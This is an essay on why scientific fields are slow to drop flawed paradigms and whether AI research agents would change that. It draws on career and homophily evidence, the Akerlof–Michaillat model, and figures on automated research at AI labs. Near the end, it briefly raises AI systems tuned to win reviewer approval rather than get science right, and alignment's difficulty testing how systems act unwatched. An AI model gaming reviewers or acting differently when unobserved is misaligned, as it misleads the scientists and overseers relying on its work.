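# How quickly scientific fields abandon flawed paradigms, and what automating research would change

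## What it means for a field to abandon a paradigm

A scientific paradigm is the theory, methods and model problems that a field takes for granted. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word this sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. On his account, most scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles inside a paradigm and very little asking whether it is right. Some paradigms turn out to be wrong. Physicians long blamed epidemics on bad air, and geologists long held that the continents do not move. Both fields abandoned these views well after the first good evidence against them appeared, and historians, sociologists and economists still argue about why such delays happen.

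The argument now matters in practice because AI companies hand parts of their own research to AI systems, and scientists elsewhere have begun to do the same. An AI system doesn't risk losing tenure or offending a mentor, but it has learned much of what it knows from the published literature, including the errors. Whether automated research would correct itself faster than human research does depends on which causes of delay matter most.

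A *flawed paradigm* is one whose central claim or method the field later judges wrong by its own standards. *Inertia* is the delay between when strong contrary evidence appears and when the field changes its practice. *Self-correction* is the process by which a field finds its errors and stops relying on them.

### A finding, a method, a paradigm

A field can give up something much smaller than a paradigm. The smallest unit is a finding, which is one reported result, such as the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure. A method is a way of producing findings, such as a statistical test, a strain of laboratory mouse, or a benchmark (a standard set of problems on which machine learning researchers compare their systems). A paradigm includes many findings, several methods, and a view of which questions are worth answering.

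A field can abandon one part of a paradigm and keep others. In 1824, Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine by reasoning from the theory that heat is a fluid. Physicists later dropped the theory but kept his result. Albert Michelson built his interferometer to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and physicists still use interferometers long after giving up the ether. Conversely, psychologists can lose confidence in one experiment but run the next with the same design, sample size and underlying theory.

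The speed at which scientists abandon a finding, a method or a paradigm is a poor guide to how quickly they abandon the other two. A finding is fairly easy to retest, and abandoning it embarrasses only a few people. A single failure is weak evidence against a method, because what matters is how often the method errs over many uses. If it errs too often, every result that rests on it becomes suspect, even though nobody has shown any particular one to be false. Paradigms are harder still to abandon. Their predictions also depend on assumptions about instruments, samples and background conditions, so when a prediction fails, defenders can nearly always blame one of those assumptions (the Duhem–Quine problem). Scientists also rarely leave a paradigm until they have another to adopt.

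Most of the good quantitative evidence concerns findings, because researchers can count and retest them. Machine learning adds evidence about methods, which calls for the same caution. Engineers who replace a training method with one that scores higher show that they will drop a method, but not that they would give up the belief that the benchmark measures anything useful.

### Replication, reproduction and retraction

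A replication is a new study that repeats an earlier one with new data to see whether the result recurs. A reproduction reruns the original code or reanalyzes the original data to check the reported numbers. (Some disciplines reverse these definitions.) A finding can be reproducible but fail to replicate, in which case the calculations were correct but the result was probably a fluke. A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, normally for serious error or misconduct. Journals seldom retract an honest paper just because later teams could not replicate it, so retraction counts include only a small part of what fields abandon.

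One failed replication is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Take a specialist who is 90% sure that an effect is real. A new study would detect a real effect 80% of the time, and would wrongly report a non-existent one 5% of the time. The study finds nothing. That outcome had a 20% chance if the effect is real and a 95% chance if it is not, so by Bayes' rule the specialist's confidence should now be

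0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.65.

A second independent failure should lower confidence in the finding to a little below 30%, and a third to about 8%. A colleague who started at 50% would already be at 17% after the first. This change in how strongly someone holds a hypothesis after new evidence is called belief revision. Because people start with different levels of confidence, two competent people can read the same failed replication and disagree about whether the finding still holds, without either being stubborn. "Strong contrary evidence" is therefore a matter of degree, which makes it hard to say exactly when inertia begins.

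### Four clocks

Asked when a field abandoned a paradigm, a historian could reasonably give four different dates.

The date when the contrary evidence appears is hard to define, since it might mean the first failed replication, the first large one, or the review that finally collected them.

Abandonment can also be dated to when specialists stop believing in the paradigm. Private belief leaves few traces. Researchers can measure it with anonymous surveys, or by asking scientists to bet on the outcome of replications, but for older cases only letters and memoirs remain. Belief can change before any evidence is published, as when researchers who could not reproduce an effect tell one another at conferences.

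Citations are a third measure of when a field abandons a paradigm, and they lag partly because research takes time to publish. A paper that appears this year was submitted some time ago and grew out of an even older project, so its reference list reflects what its authors thought then.

Funding and hiring are often the last to change. A grant commits money for several years, a doctoral student spends about as long learning one set of methods, and a permanent post can keep a specialist in a department for three decades. Occasionally funding shifts first, because a newer topic looks more exciting, though nobody has refuted the old one.

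People who call a field quick or slow to abandon a paradigm are measuring between two of these dates, often without saying which. The choice also matters for automation, because if AI systems made replications nearly free, contrary evidence would arrive sooner but grants would run as long as before.

### What citation counts miss

Databases make citations easy to count, so much of the quantitative work on abandonment relies on them. But a raw count combines papers that cite a result to refute it with those that endorse it. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* examined four prominent psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted, and counted favourable and unfavourable citations separately. Favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly, so a combined count hides part of an already small correction.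 Most articles that cited the original findings did not cite the replication, and such citations don't show whether an author was unaware of the replication or knew of it and left it out.

Citation counts can also understate how much a field relies on a paradigm. Hardly anyone cites a source for using a standard significance test. A mistaken assumption in a textbook, a clinical guideline or the default settings of a software package can shape thousands of studies that never cite the paper it came from. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for the extreme case, in which people accept an idea so completely that they stop naming its source. Citations to a paradigm's founding papers can therefore fall because the field has accepted the paradigm.

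Citation counts also need a baseline. Most papers are cited less as they age, whether or not they are right, while the growth of publishing pushes citation totals up. A drop after a refutation is informative only when compared with citations to similar papers that nobody refuted.

### Why there is no general rate

Nobody can compute how long fields take on average to abandon a flawed paradigm, because the average would have to include flawed paradigms that are still accepted, and those look like sound science to the people working in them. Historians study the cases that ended, and an average over those cases is too short. Suppose a science adopted ten flawed paradigms in the same year, gave up five of them after 10 years, and still holds the other five after 50. A historian who can identify only the first five would report an average life of 10 years, when the true average is at least 30.

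There is also a bias in the other direction. The famous cases were probably slower than typical ones, because a forty-year dispute makes a better book than an error that its own discoverers fixed within months. Nobody can correct for these two biases because their sizes are unknown.

In hindsight, a result may look decisive when at the time it looked like one of a dozen anomalies, the rest of which later went away. A scientist who ignored all twelve was right about eleven, but looks obstinate if the delay is measured from the one that held up. Scientists can also be wrong to call an idea flawed. Most geologists dismissed continental drift for decades before they adopted a version of it. For a particular case, researchers can state two of the four dates and report the gap between them, but that is narrower than a rate.

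### What "automating research" means in late 2026

"Automating research" covers everything from a chatbot that tidies a manuscript to a system that runs a project on its own. The most relevant case here is the AI research agent, a language model run in a loop with tools to carry out research tasks such as writing code, running an experiment and analysing the output. AI companies are the heaviest documented users, and nearly all the figures about them are self-reported.

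OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

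In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for laboratories to be more open about such numbers, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company's own figure was 26%. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, it said Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to its code base, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. The 90% figure is more striking but probably less informative, since a company could have AI write nearly all its code and still have people choose every experiment.

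Anthropic made a stronger claim in the same filing. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is met when one year brings as much progress as would otherwise take two and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company now considers the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

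The one substantial outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found human researchers still in control. These estimates measure progress on benchmarks, which is narrower than progress in understanding. Outsiders also cannot retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence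 METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Anthropic sorted about 207,000 research sessions from August and September by task. In the sessions outside its coding tool, data analysis made up 33.7%, writing and communication 32%, and developing ideas and hypotheses 4.2%, according to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Researchers spend about 7% of their working time on ideas and hypotheses.

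Agents can do more than this in theoretical fields, where a proof or a calculation needs no laboratory. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making correct, useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but a full review would take them months, so the overall error rate is unknown.

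Whether a field abandons a paradigm depends more on which decisions people keep for themselves than on how much work they delegate to AI agents. OpenAI divides AI research into six phases, beginning with deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced, and people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A field keeps or drops a paradigm through these decisions. For now, agents do a great deal of work within paradigms that people have chosen, and there is little record of them choosing paradigms themselves.

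### Candidate sources of inertia

Five explanations for the delay recur in the literature, and they are compatible with one another:

- Careers: scientists who built their standing on a theory lose by its fall, and in the extreme version, known as Planck's principle, a new theory wins by outliving its opponents and not by persuading them.
- Prestige: referees and hiring committees defer to eminent colleagues and favour people who share their own beliefs, a tendency called homophily.
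- Weak tests: some fields have little power, in the sense that their evidence does not reliably tell a better theory from a worse one.
- Selection of results: researchers and journals publish successes and leave failures in the drawer, so the published record overstates the support for a claim.
- Literature anchoring: researchers, and AI systems trained on their papers, take published claims as the starting point whether or not those claims have held up.

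## The view that careers and standing hold fields back

The physicist Max Planck doubted that scientists give up a theory because someone has shown them it is wrong. In his *Scientific Autobiography* he wrote that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents". He thought that the opponents eventually die and a generation grows up knowing the new idea from the start. He made a similar point in a second passage, which BeerLab's *Max Planck on how science progresses* also quotes, writing that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul".

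Nintil's *Age and science* collects versions of this complaint from before Planck, including Charles Darwin's hope that "young and rising naturalists" would judge his theory fairly. Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley suggested strangling men of science at sixty, before age made them resist new truths.

Planck's own experience fits his principle poorly. He worked on the second law of thermodynamics for roughly the first fifteen years of his career, and a school of physicists and chemists led by Wilhelm Ostwald opposed him. But his ideas seem to have won general acceptance little more than ten years after he first sought recognition for them. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did much to persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

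Kuhn quoted both Darwin and Planck in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, but he did not think scientists who resisted a new paradigm were merely too proud to admit a mistake. He argued that logic and experiment alone cannot settle a choice between paradigms, and wrote that "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community" (quoted in Today in Science History). If he was right, it matters a great deal who belongs to that community and whose opinion counts.

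### What a scientist stands to lose

The modern version of the view doesn't need anybody to be stubborn. A cell biologist may spend fifteen years mastering one experimental system, build a laboratory around it and train a dozen students to use it. If her field decides that the system gives misleading results, most of that investment is worth little elsewhere. She is also one of the people best qualified to judge the question, so journals send her the critical papers to review. Grant panels and hiring committees rely on people like her too, and they find it easiest to see the merit in work that resembles their own. (George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat have modelled how this sort of favouritism combines with weak evidence to keep false beliefs alive.)

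Younger scientists have different reasons for caution. According to The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, scientists have one chance to show that their research programme is worthwhile before a tenure review, which decides whether their post becomes permanent, so they pick projects that will reliably yield papers. In a 2015 Pew survey, 69% of scientists from the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. A young scientist who tried to disprove a leading theory might need years and might fail, and would then have to ask the theory's supporters for a job.

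Outsiders can work on something else. The historian Mott Greene wryly described this happening in geology, where most people did not want to study a difficult new theory. In his account, they risked being wrong whether they supported or opposed it, so they waited until someone they trusted, admired or feared took a side.

If this view is correct, much of the damage is research that never gets done, which historians cannot count. The ideal test would be to remove powerful scientists from their fields at random and see who entered those fields afterwards.

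### What happens when a star scientist dies

Early deaths come fairly close to that experiment. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) began with 12,935 elite academic life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for large grants, heavy citation, patents, prizes or membership of the national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly. On average they had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

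The study had to define a star's field without using citations or collaborations, because a star's death might change both. Azoulay and his co-authors took every paper from the last five years of a star's life on which the star was the last author, who in the life sciences is usually the head of the laboratory. They then found related articles with a tool in PubMed, the biomedical literature database, that compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each paper and its related articles counted as one subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, and one of them, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total. These were narrow, because half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no articles in common.

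Research topics also rise and fade without anyone dying, so the study needed a comparison group. For each star's paper, the economists looked in the same journal and year for papers whose last author was a star who was still alive. They kept those with a similar number of authors and citations and a last author within five years of the dead star's age. One match for Herskowitz's paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. This gave 31,142 control subfields, to each of which they assigned the year of death from its match. They then estimated

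expected papers per year = exp(β₁ × After + β₂ × After × Died + subfield, age and year effects).

*After* is 1 in the years following the real or assigned death, and *Died* is 1 for subfields whose star actually died. β₂ therefore measures how much those subfields diverged from the controls, and 100 × (exp(β₂) − 1) converts it to a percentage. The counts exclude the star's own papers because losing them would automatically produce a drop.

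After a star scientist died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% (the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 15%). Co-authors had written about 11% of the papers before the death, so the total rose by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change. NIH grants fell by about 23% for co-authors and rose by about 12% for others. Both changes in publication grew over the following years. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more believable that the deaths caused the difference.

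Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers were not necessarily beginners. They worked on the subfield's central questions, brought in ideas from elsewhere and drew on more recent literature. The number of articles that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14%, with no increase among those that did.

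The non-collaborators' papers were cited unusually often. Azoulay and colleagues ranked them by their eventual citations against all papers published in the same year. The number of papers in the bottom quarter did not increase, while the number in the top 1% rose by about 38%.

### Which barriers kept people out

The data give little support to the idea that stars used their positions to exclude people. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and only three edited a journal.

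To look for other barriers, the economists split the subfields at the median of several characteristics and compared the rise in non-collaborators' papers above and below each median. The table shows their coefficients converted to percentages. The last four rows cover only the subfields of the more highly cited stars, because most of the entry took place there.

| Characteristic | Change when below the median | Change when above the median |
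|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Similarity of the subfield's articles to one another | +22% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's co-authors | +16% | +9% |
| Star's co-authors on NIH review panels | +14% | −8% |
| Co-authors' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

The more eminent the star, the more outsiders entered the subfield after the star's death. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that outsiders had been unwilling to compete with a famous scientist, even when that scientist did nothing to stop them. Entry also seems to have been weaker where the star's surviving co-authors had more influence over money and journals, and where the subfield was already tightly focused. The evidence about co-authors and focus is less secure, because several of the differences are not statistically significant and subfields that differ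 in one of these ways probably differ in others.

Most of the increase came from subfields whose star died relatively young. For older stars, the effect was small and imprecisely estimated. This fits poorly with Planck's view, because if the main obstacle were old scientists defending the ideas of their youth, their deaths should have produced the largest increase. Perhaps the older stars had already given up some control over their subfields.

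### Why this does not show that the stars were wrong

The study shows blocked entry into subfields, but it does not measure whether the star scientists' theories were true. A star with correct theories could produce the same pattern. An outsider might sensibly avoid a subfield because its leader is right, has the best laboratory and will probably get to the next result first. When that leader dies, the subfield becomes attractive again, even though nobody has refuted the leader's theories.

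Azoulay and his co-authors checked whether the entrants had displaced earlier work, using an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith developed. The index is based on whether later papers that cite an article also cite the work it built on. If they don't, the article has probably made its predecessors obsolete. The entrants' papers mostly added new approaches alongside the old ones and did not radically disrupt their subfields by this measure.

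The gain to science as a whole is also unclear. Researchers who entered a star's subfield after the star's death did not publish more in total, because they did less work elsewhere. In their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they thought it quite unlikely that stars were bad for science overall.

Blocking outsiders from a field could still prolong a flawed paradigm, because outsiders with different methods are among the people most likely to find contrary evidence. If they stay away, that evidence arrives later, though how much later is unknown. Azoulay and his co-authors also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where a few very large teams share expensive equipment. They leave open whether the results hold in industrial research, where most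 of the documented use of AI agents takes place.

### Do older scientists really hold out?

Planck's literal claim is easier to test, because historians can often tell when a scientist accepted a theory. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested it for Darwin's theory in 1978, using the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869. Among scientists who had accepted evolution by 1869, age did not predict who accepted it sooner. But the minority who still held out after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence on acceptance.

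In chemistry, H. Gilman McCann found that younger authors were more likely to use Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory in papers from 1760 to 1795. But the first converts were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists took the lead in adopting the theory only after 1785, when it was already winning acceptance.

Peter Messeri found a more striking version of this sequence among 96 North American earth scientists. Those who had adopted the idea of a mobile crust by 1963, when most geologists still rejected it, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For adopters in 1964, the gap was 23 years. It narrowed and then reversed from 1966, as evidence from the sea floor made the idea respectable. Messeri argues that supporting an unpopular theory is risky, and that senior scientists are in a better position to take the risk. If he is right, career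 concerns slow a field down mainly by holding back younger scientists.

Generational change is also too slow to explain some revolutions. The physicist Trefil says that once the data came in, geologists gave up the theory of a fixed Earth in less than five years. If a career lasts 35 years, only about one geologist in seven would have retired in that time, so most of the others must have changed their minds. The cognitive scientist Mercier thinks this is typical. He points out that once Lavoisier had produced a version of his theory that explained the main phenomena, chemists accepted it within years.

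These tests cover only theories that won, so they would miss any good theory that senior scientists had permanently suppressed. They also measure acceptance, and a scientist who accepts an established theory may still be unwilling to try an untested one. Diverse Education describes a study by Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen, who searched biomedical papers for newly introduced terms and found that early-career scientists were more likely to try newer ideas.

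The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they first appear to. Once the evidence is overwhelming, resisting it does a scientist more harm than accepting it, and most scientists, old and young, convert. Standing probably matters more earlier, when the evidence is ambiguous and someone has to decide whether an alternative deserves several years of work.

### What the view predicts for AI researchers

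An AI research agent has no tenure review to pass and no former students to protect. Its operators can restart it when a project fails. They can also assign it to replications, which bring human scientists little credit if the original result holds up and some enmity if it doesn't. If careers and standing cause most of the delay in abandoning flawed paradigms, handing research to such agents should shorten that delay considerably.

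The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* comes close to this argument. It says that human authors have an incentive to make the largest claims they can, while agents have time to check the data and code behind every claim, and that AI "may, in fact, become more rigorous than human peer review". The optimistic case in Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* includes the hope that AI will "replicate findings at scales that build genuine confidence in results".

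The study of star scientists suggests another advantage of automating research. A human outsider who enters a new subfield has to learn it and drop other work, whereas an operator can pay for the computing time to run another copy of an agent and leave the first one running.

This makes the view testable. If it is right, automation should speed up correction most in subfields with a dominant figure or a close circle of influential co-authors. The first sign should be that contrary evidence appears sooner, because deterrence affects what people choose to study. The speedup should also be larger where an agent can work entirely on a computer than where it needs a laboratory controlled by the dominant figure's colleagues. If correction remained just as slow in those subfields after agents had made replications cheap and plentiful, careers would look like a minor cause of the delay.

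Restarting an AI agent changes less than the death of a scientific opponent does in Planck's account, where the death matters because the successor learned something different. A restart clears a project's working record, including any attachment to the first hypothesis, but the same trained model begins again with the same general knowledge and habits. The restart also loses any contrary evidence from the earlier run that nobody saved.

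### Who replaces the model, and on what criterion

A new model is the closer equivalent of a new generation of scientists. AI companies replace their models far more often than universities replace their professors, but turnover alone may not solve Planck's problem, because people decide when to retire a model and what should succeed it. A company may choose a model for its benchmark scores, its cost or customers' preferences, and a model chosen that way won't necessarily abandon a flawed theory at the right time.

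*Second half of AI for science* (2026) criticizes developers of AI scientists for "optimizing the art of getting past the gate instead of getting the science right". Suppose a company picks its next research model by how often reviewers approve of the papers it writes. If the reviewers share a flawed paradigm, a model that works fluently within it will beat one that questions it, and replacing models frequently will entrench the error. Scoring models on whether their claims survive later replication would counteract this, but it would be slower and more expensive because the company would have to wait for the replications.

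Replacing AI models would also change a field more abruptly than professors' retirements do. Professors leave one at a time, and their successors trained in different places. When thousands of laboratories use the same model, an update could change the assumptions behind much of a field's work within weeks. That could end a bad paradigm or remove a useful minority view.

Human careers continue in the meantime. The Transmitter's essay itself predicts that people will keep choosing the questions and allocating resources, at least in the near future. Cosmos Institute objects more sharply that AI is "solving the wrong layer entirely" if the problem is tenure rules and funding that favours established laboratories. Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence* suggests that competition might even intensify. As AI-assisted laboratories produce more papers, attention from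 readers and funders would become scarcer, and laboratories would turn to whatever measures of success still count.

Agents might also acquire something like career incentives of their own, but even if they don't, the incentives of the people directing them could still hold a field back. The outsiders in the star study mostly stayed away from a subfield because of its leader's reputation, and a laboratory head deciding where to send a hundred agents faces a similar choice. She may not want to spend her budget testing the best-known result of a colleague who will review her next grant. If she runs the test and the result fails, she still has to decide whether to publish the failure.

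## The view that weak tests hold fields back

On this view, weak tests are the main reason fields are slow to abandon bad paradigms. Even if most scientists convert once the evidence is overwhelming, a field can keep a bad paradigm because its evidence never becomes overwhelming. A macroeconomist cannot rerun a recession with a different interest rate, and an anthropologist may have only a few hundred people to study. When the evidence barely separates a good paradigm from a bad one, reputation and loyalty have more influence on which one scientists accept.

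### Why a failed prediction settles so little

Astronomy offers a clear case of the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a list of the other bodies pulling on the planet, estimates of their masses and the assumption that the telescope is reasonably accurate. If the planet appears elsewhere, at least one of these is wrong, but the astronomer can't tell which by logic alone.

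When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where that planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit also drifted slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet. Astronomers looked for it for decades and found nothing, but they kept Newton's theory until Einstein explained the drift in 1915.

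The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists normally behave this way. According to the summary in PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, he held that they work in research programmes with a hard core of laws, which they refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to abandon. Newton's laws were the hard core here, and the number of planets was part of the belt. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. He argued that even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory of gravity, scientists rejected the theory only because Einstein had given them another.

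Adjusting the belt was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury, but in 1860 nobody could have told the two cases apart. Critics see the same kind of adjustment in research on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that many researchers attribute to runaway inflammation. *Chasing the Ghost* argues that when results contradict this theory, researchers blame the design or conduct of the experiment. Any of these excuses may be correct, because experiments do go wrong, but they become a problem when the field has no way to check them.

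### How a false paradigm can survive for good

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that ambiguous evidence slows the social sciences down, but that they would still weed out false theories eventually. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, built a mathematical model in which, contrary to Friedman's argument, false theories can persist indefinitely.

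Their imaginary field has two paradigms, Better and Worse. Better describes the world more accurately, but nobody knows that. Each tenured scientist trains students at rate λ, and students keep their adviser's paradigm for life. When a student comes up for tenure, one tenured scientist, picked at random, decides the case. Successful candidates train students of their own, and the rest leave the field. The share of tenured scientists who hold Better is σ.

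Suppose first that evaluators are impartial. Better candidates do better research on average, but luck and skill matter too, so evaluators make mistakes. They deny tenure to a fraction α of Better candidates and to a larger fraction, 1 − β, of Worse candidates, so a fraction β of Worse candidates get tenure. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the *power* of the field, after the power of a statistical test, which is its probability of rejecting a false hypothesis.

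Now add homophily, with strength ε. An evaluator who shares a Better candidate's paradigm denies tenure with probability (1 − ε)α, while one from the other camp does so with probability (1 + ε)α. A Worse candidate gets tenure with probability (1 + ε)β from a sympathetic evaluator and (1 − ε)β from an unsympathetic one. Averaging over evaluators gives

Better candidate's chance of tenure = 1 − α[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

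Worse candidate's chance of tenure = β[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)].

Subtracting the second from the first gives the Better candidates' advantage,

J(σ) = 1 − (α + β)[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)].

Both camps train students at the same rate and retire at the same rate, so this advantage alone determines which camp grows faster. The share of scientists who hold the better paradigm changes according to

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ).

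The share rises when J is positive and falls when J is negative. J is lowest when σ is close to zero, because almost every evaluator then favours Worse candidates. If J is not negative even there, the better paradigm always takes over in the end. That requires

1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε).

If power is lower than this, the field has a tipping point at

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β)/(ε(α + β))].

A better paradigm takes over if it starts above σ*, but below that it dwindles towards zero and the worse paradigm survives permanently. Friedman is right if there is no homophily, because then there is no tipping point.

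### Two fields with different tests

In each of two hypothetical fields, impartial evaluators would deny tenure to 40% of Better candidates, homophily is 0.1, and 10% of tenured scientists hold the better paradigm. The power needed to guarantee that paradigm's success is 0.4 + 0.1/1.1, or about 49%. One field has a power of 60% and the other 45%.

| | Power of 60% | Power of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Better candidates who get tenure | 56.8% | 56.8% |
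| Worse candidates who get tenure | 43.2% | 59.4% |
| Advantage of Better candidates, J | +0.136 | −0.026 |
| Paradigm that takes over | Better | Worse |

In the weaker field, candidates who hold the better paradigm do better work but get tenure less often, because nine in ten evaluators hold the other one. The tipping point there is about 24% of tenured scientists. If 30% had held the better paradigm at the start, its candidates would have had a slight edge (58.4% against 57.2%) and would eventually have taken over.

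A modest improvement in the tests can also start a scientific revolution in the weaker field, provided somebody still holds the better paradigm. If the better paradigm's share is 10%, raising power from 45% to just over 47.4% would turn J positive. If the share had already shrunk to 1%, power would have to reach about 48.9%.

Akerlof and Michaillat's clearest historical example is Copernicus's theory that the earth orbits the sun, which won few converts for almost a century. Astronomers could make the older, earth-centred system fit awkward observations by adding epicycles, small circles on top of a planet's main circle. That became much harder after 1609, when Galileo's telescopes showed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus. But a new instrument strengthens a field's tests only once the field accepts its readings, and Lakatos thought theologians were right to point out that Galileo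 had almost no theory of optics to explain why anyone should trust a telescope.

Good tests also don't help if the people who control promotion ignore the results. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies for years after comparative data had shown no gain in survival over less drastic operations, and a trainee's career depended on being able to perform a radical mastectomy.

### Which assumptions carry the result

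The tipping point requires some homophily, but very little can be enough. If homophily is cut from 0.1 to 0.01, the field with a power of 45% no longer has a tipping point, because one now appears only when power is below about 41%. At a power of 40.5%, however, homophily of 0.01 still puts the tipping point at about 25%. As power falls towards α, the tipping point approaches one half, however weak the homophily is.

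The assumption that nobody changes sides is harder to accept. Even in the field with a power of 60%, if each tenured scientist puts forward a candidate every five years, the better paradigm takes nearly seventy years to grow from 10% of the field to half, whereas geologists gave up the idea that continents stay fixed in less than five years. When the evidence is strong, fields seem to change mostly through persuasion, which the model leaves out. The model probably describes fields with weak evidence better, since scientists there have less reason to change their minds.

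*Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), an earlier version of the model, relaxes this assumption by letting some students defect to the rival paradigm, equally often in each direction. If defection is rare, the trap remains. If it is frequent and the tests can distinguish the paradigms at all, the better paradigm always ends up with a majority, though never with the whole field.

The same paper varies the two camps' bias and output. Only the old camp's bias determines whether the trap exists, because newcomers who favour their own side make little difference while there are very few of them. Output can matter more than bias, since scientists in the worse paradigm can take over without any favouritism if they train enough extra students. In the example with a power of 60%, they would need to train more than 1.5 times as many as their rivals (0.6/0.4). By analogy, AI agents could entrench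 a bad paradigm if they made publishable work much easier to produce within it than within its rival.

The evidence for the model consists of four historical cases that fit it. The model shows that a permanent trap is possible, but Akerlof and Michaillat do not estimate α, β or ε for any real field, so their work does not show how common such traps are.

### Where automation should help

If weak tests cause most of the delay, automation should speed up correction wherever a decisive test exists and mainly requires labour or computing time. An AI agent can rerun a disputed analysis on a public dataset, check a long proof, or repeat a simulation with a thousand settings. Machine learning is the obvious candidate for faster correction, because its researchers can often test a method by training a model and scoring it.

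Automation would probably help much less where nobody can run the decisive test. In *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Michaillat doubts that the social sciences will ever match the power of the natural sciences, and notes that economists can hardly experiment on entire countries. Faster data analysis does not remove that limit. An AI system could still help by inventing a new kind of measurement, as telescope makers did for astronomy, but that would take more than running existing tests more often.

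This view predicts the largest gains in subfields where decisive tests are cheap to run, whoever leads them, while the careers view predicts the largest gains in subfields with a dominant figure. Comparing two subfields with equally dominant leaders but very different tests would help tell the two views apart.

### Alignment research has weak tests

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Researchers can't simply release a powerful system and count how often it does something catastrophic, so they rely on proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what these results imply about the powerful system.

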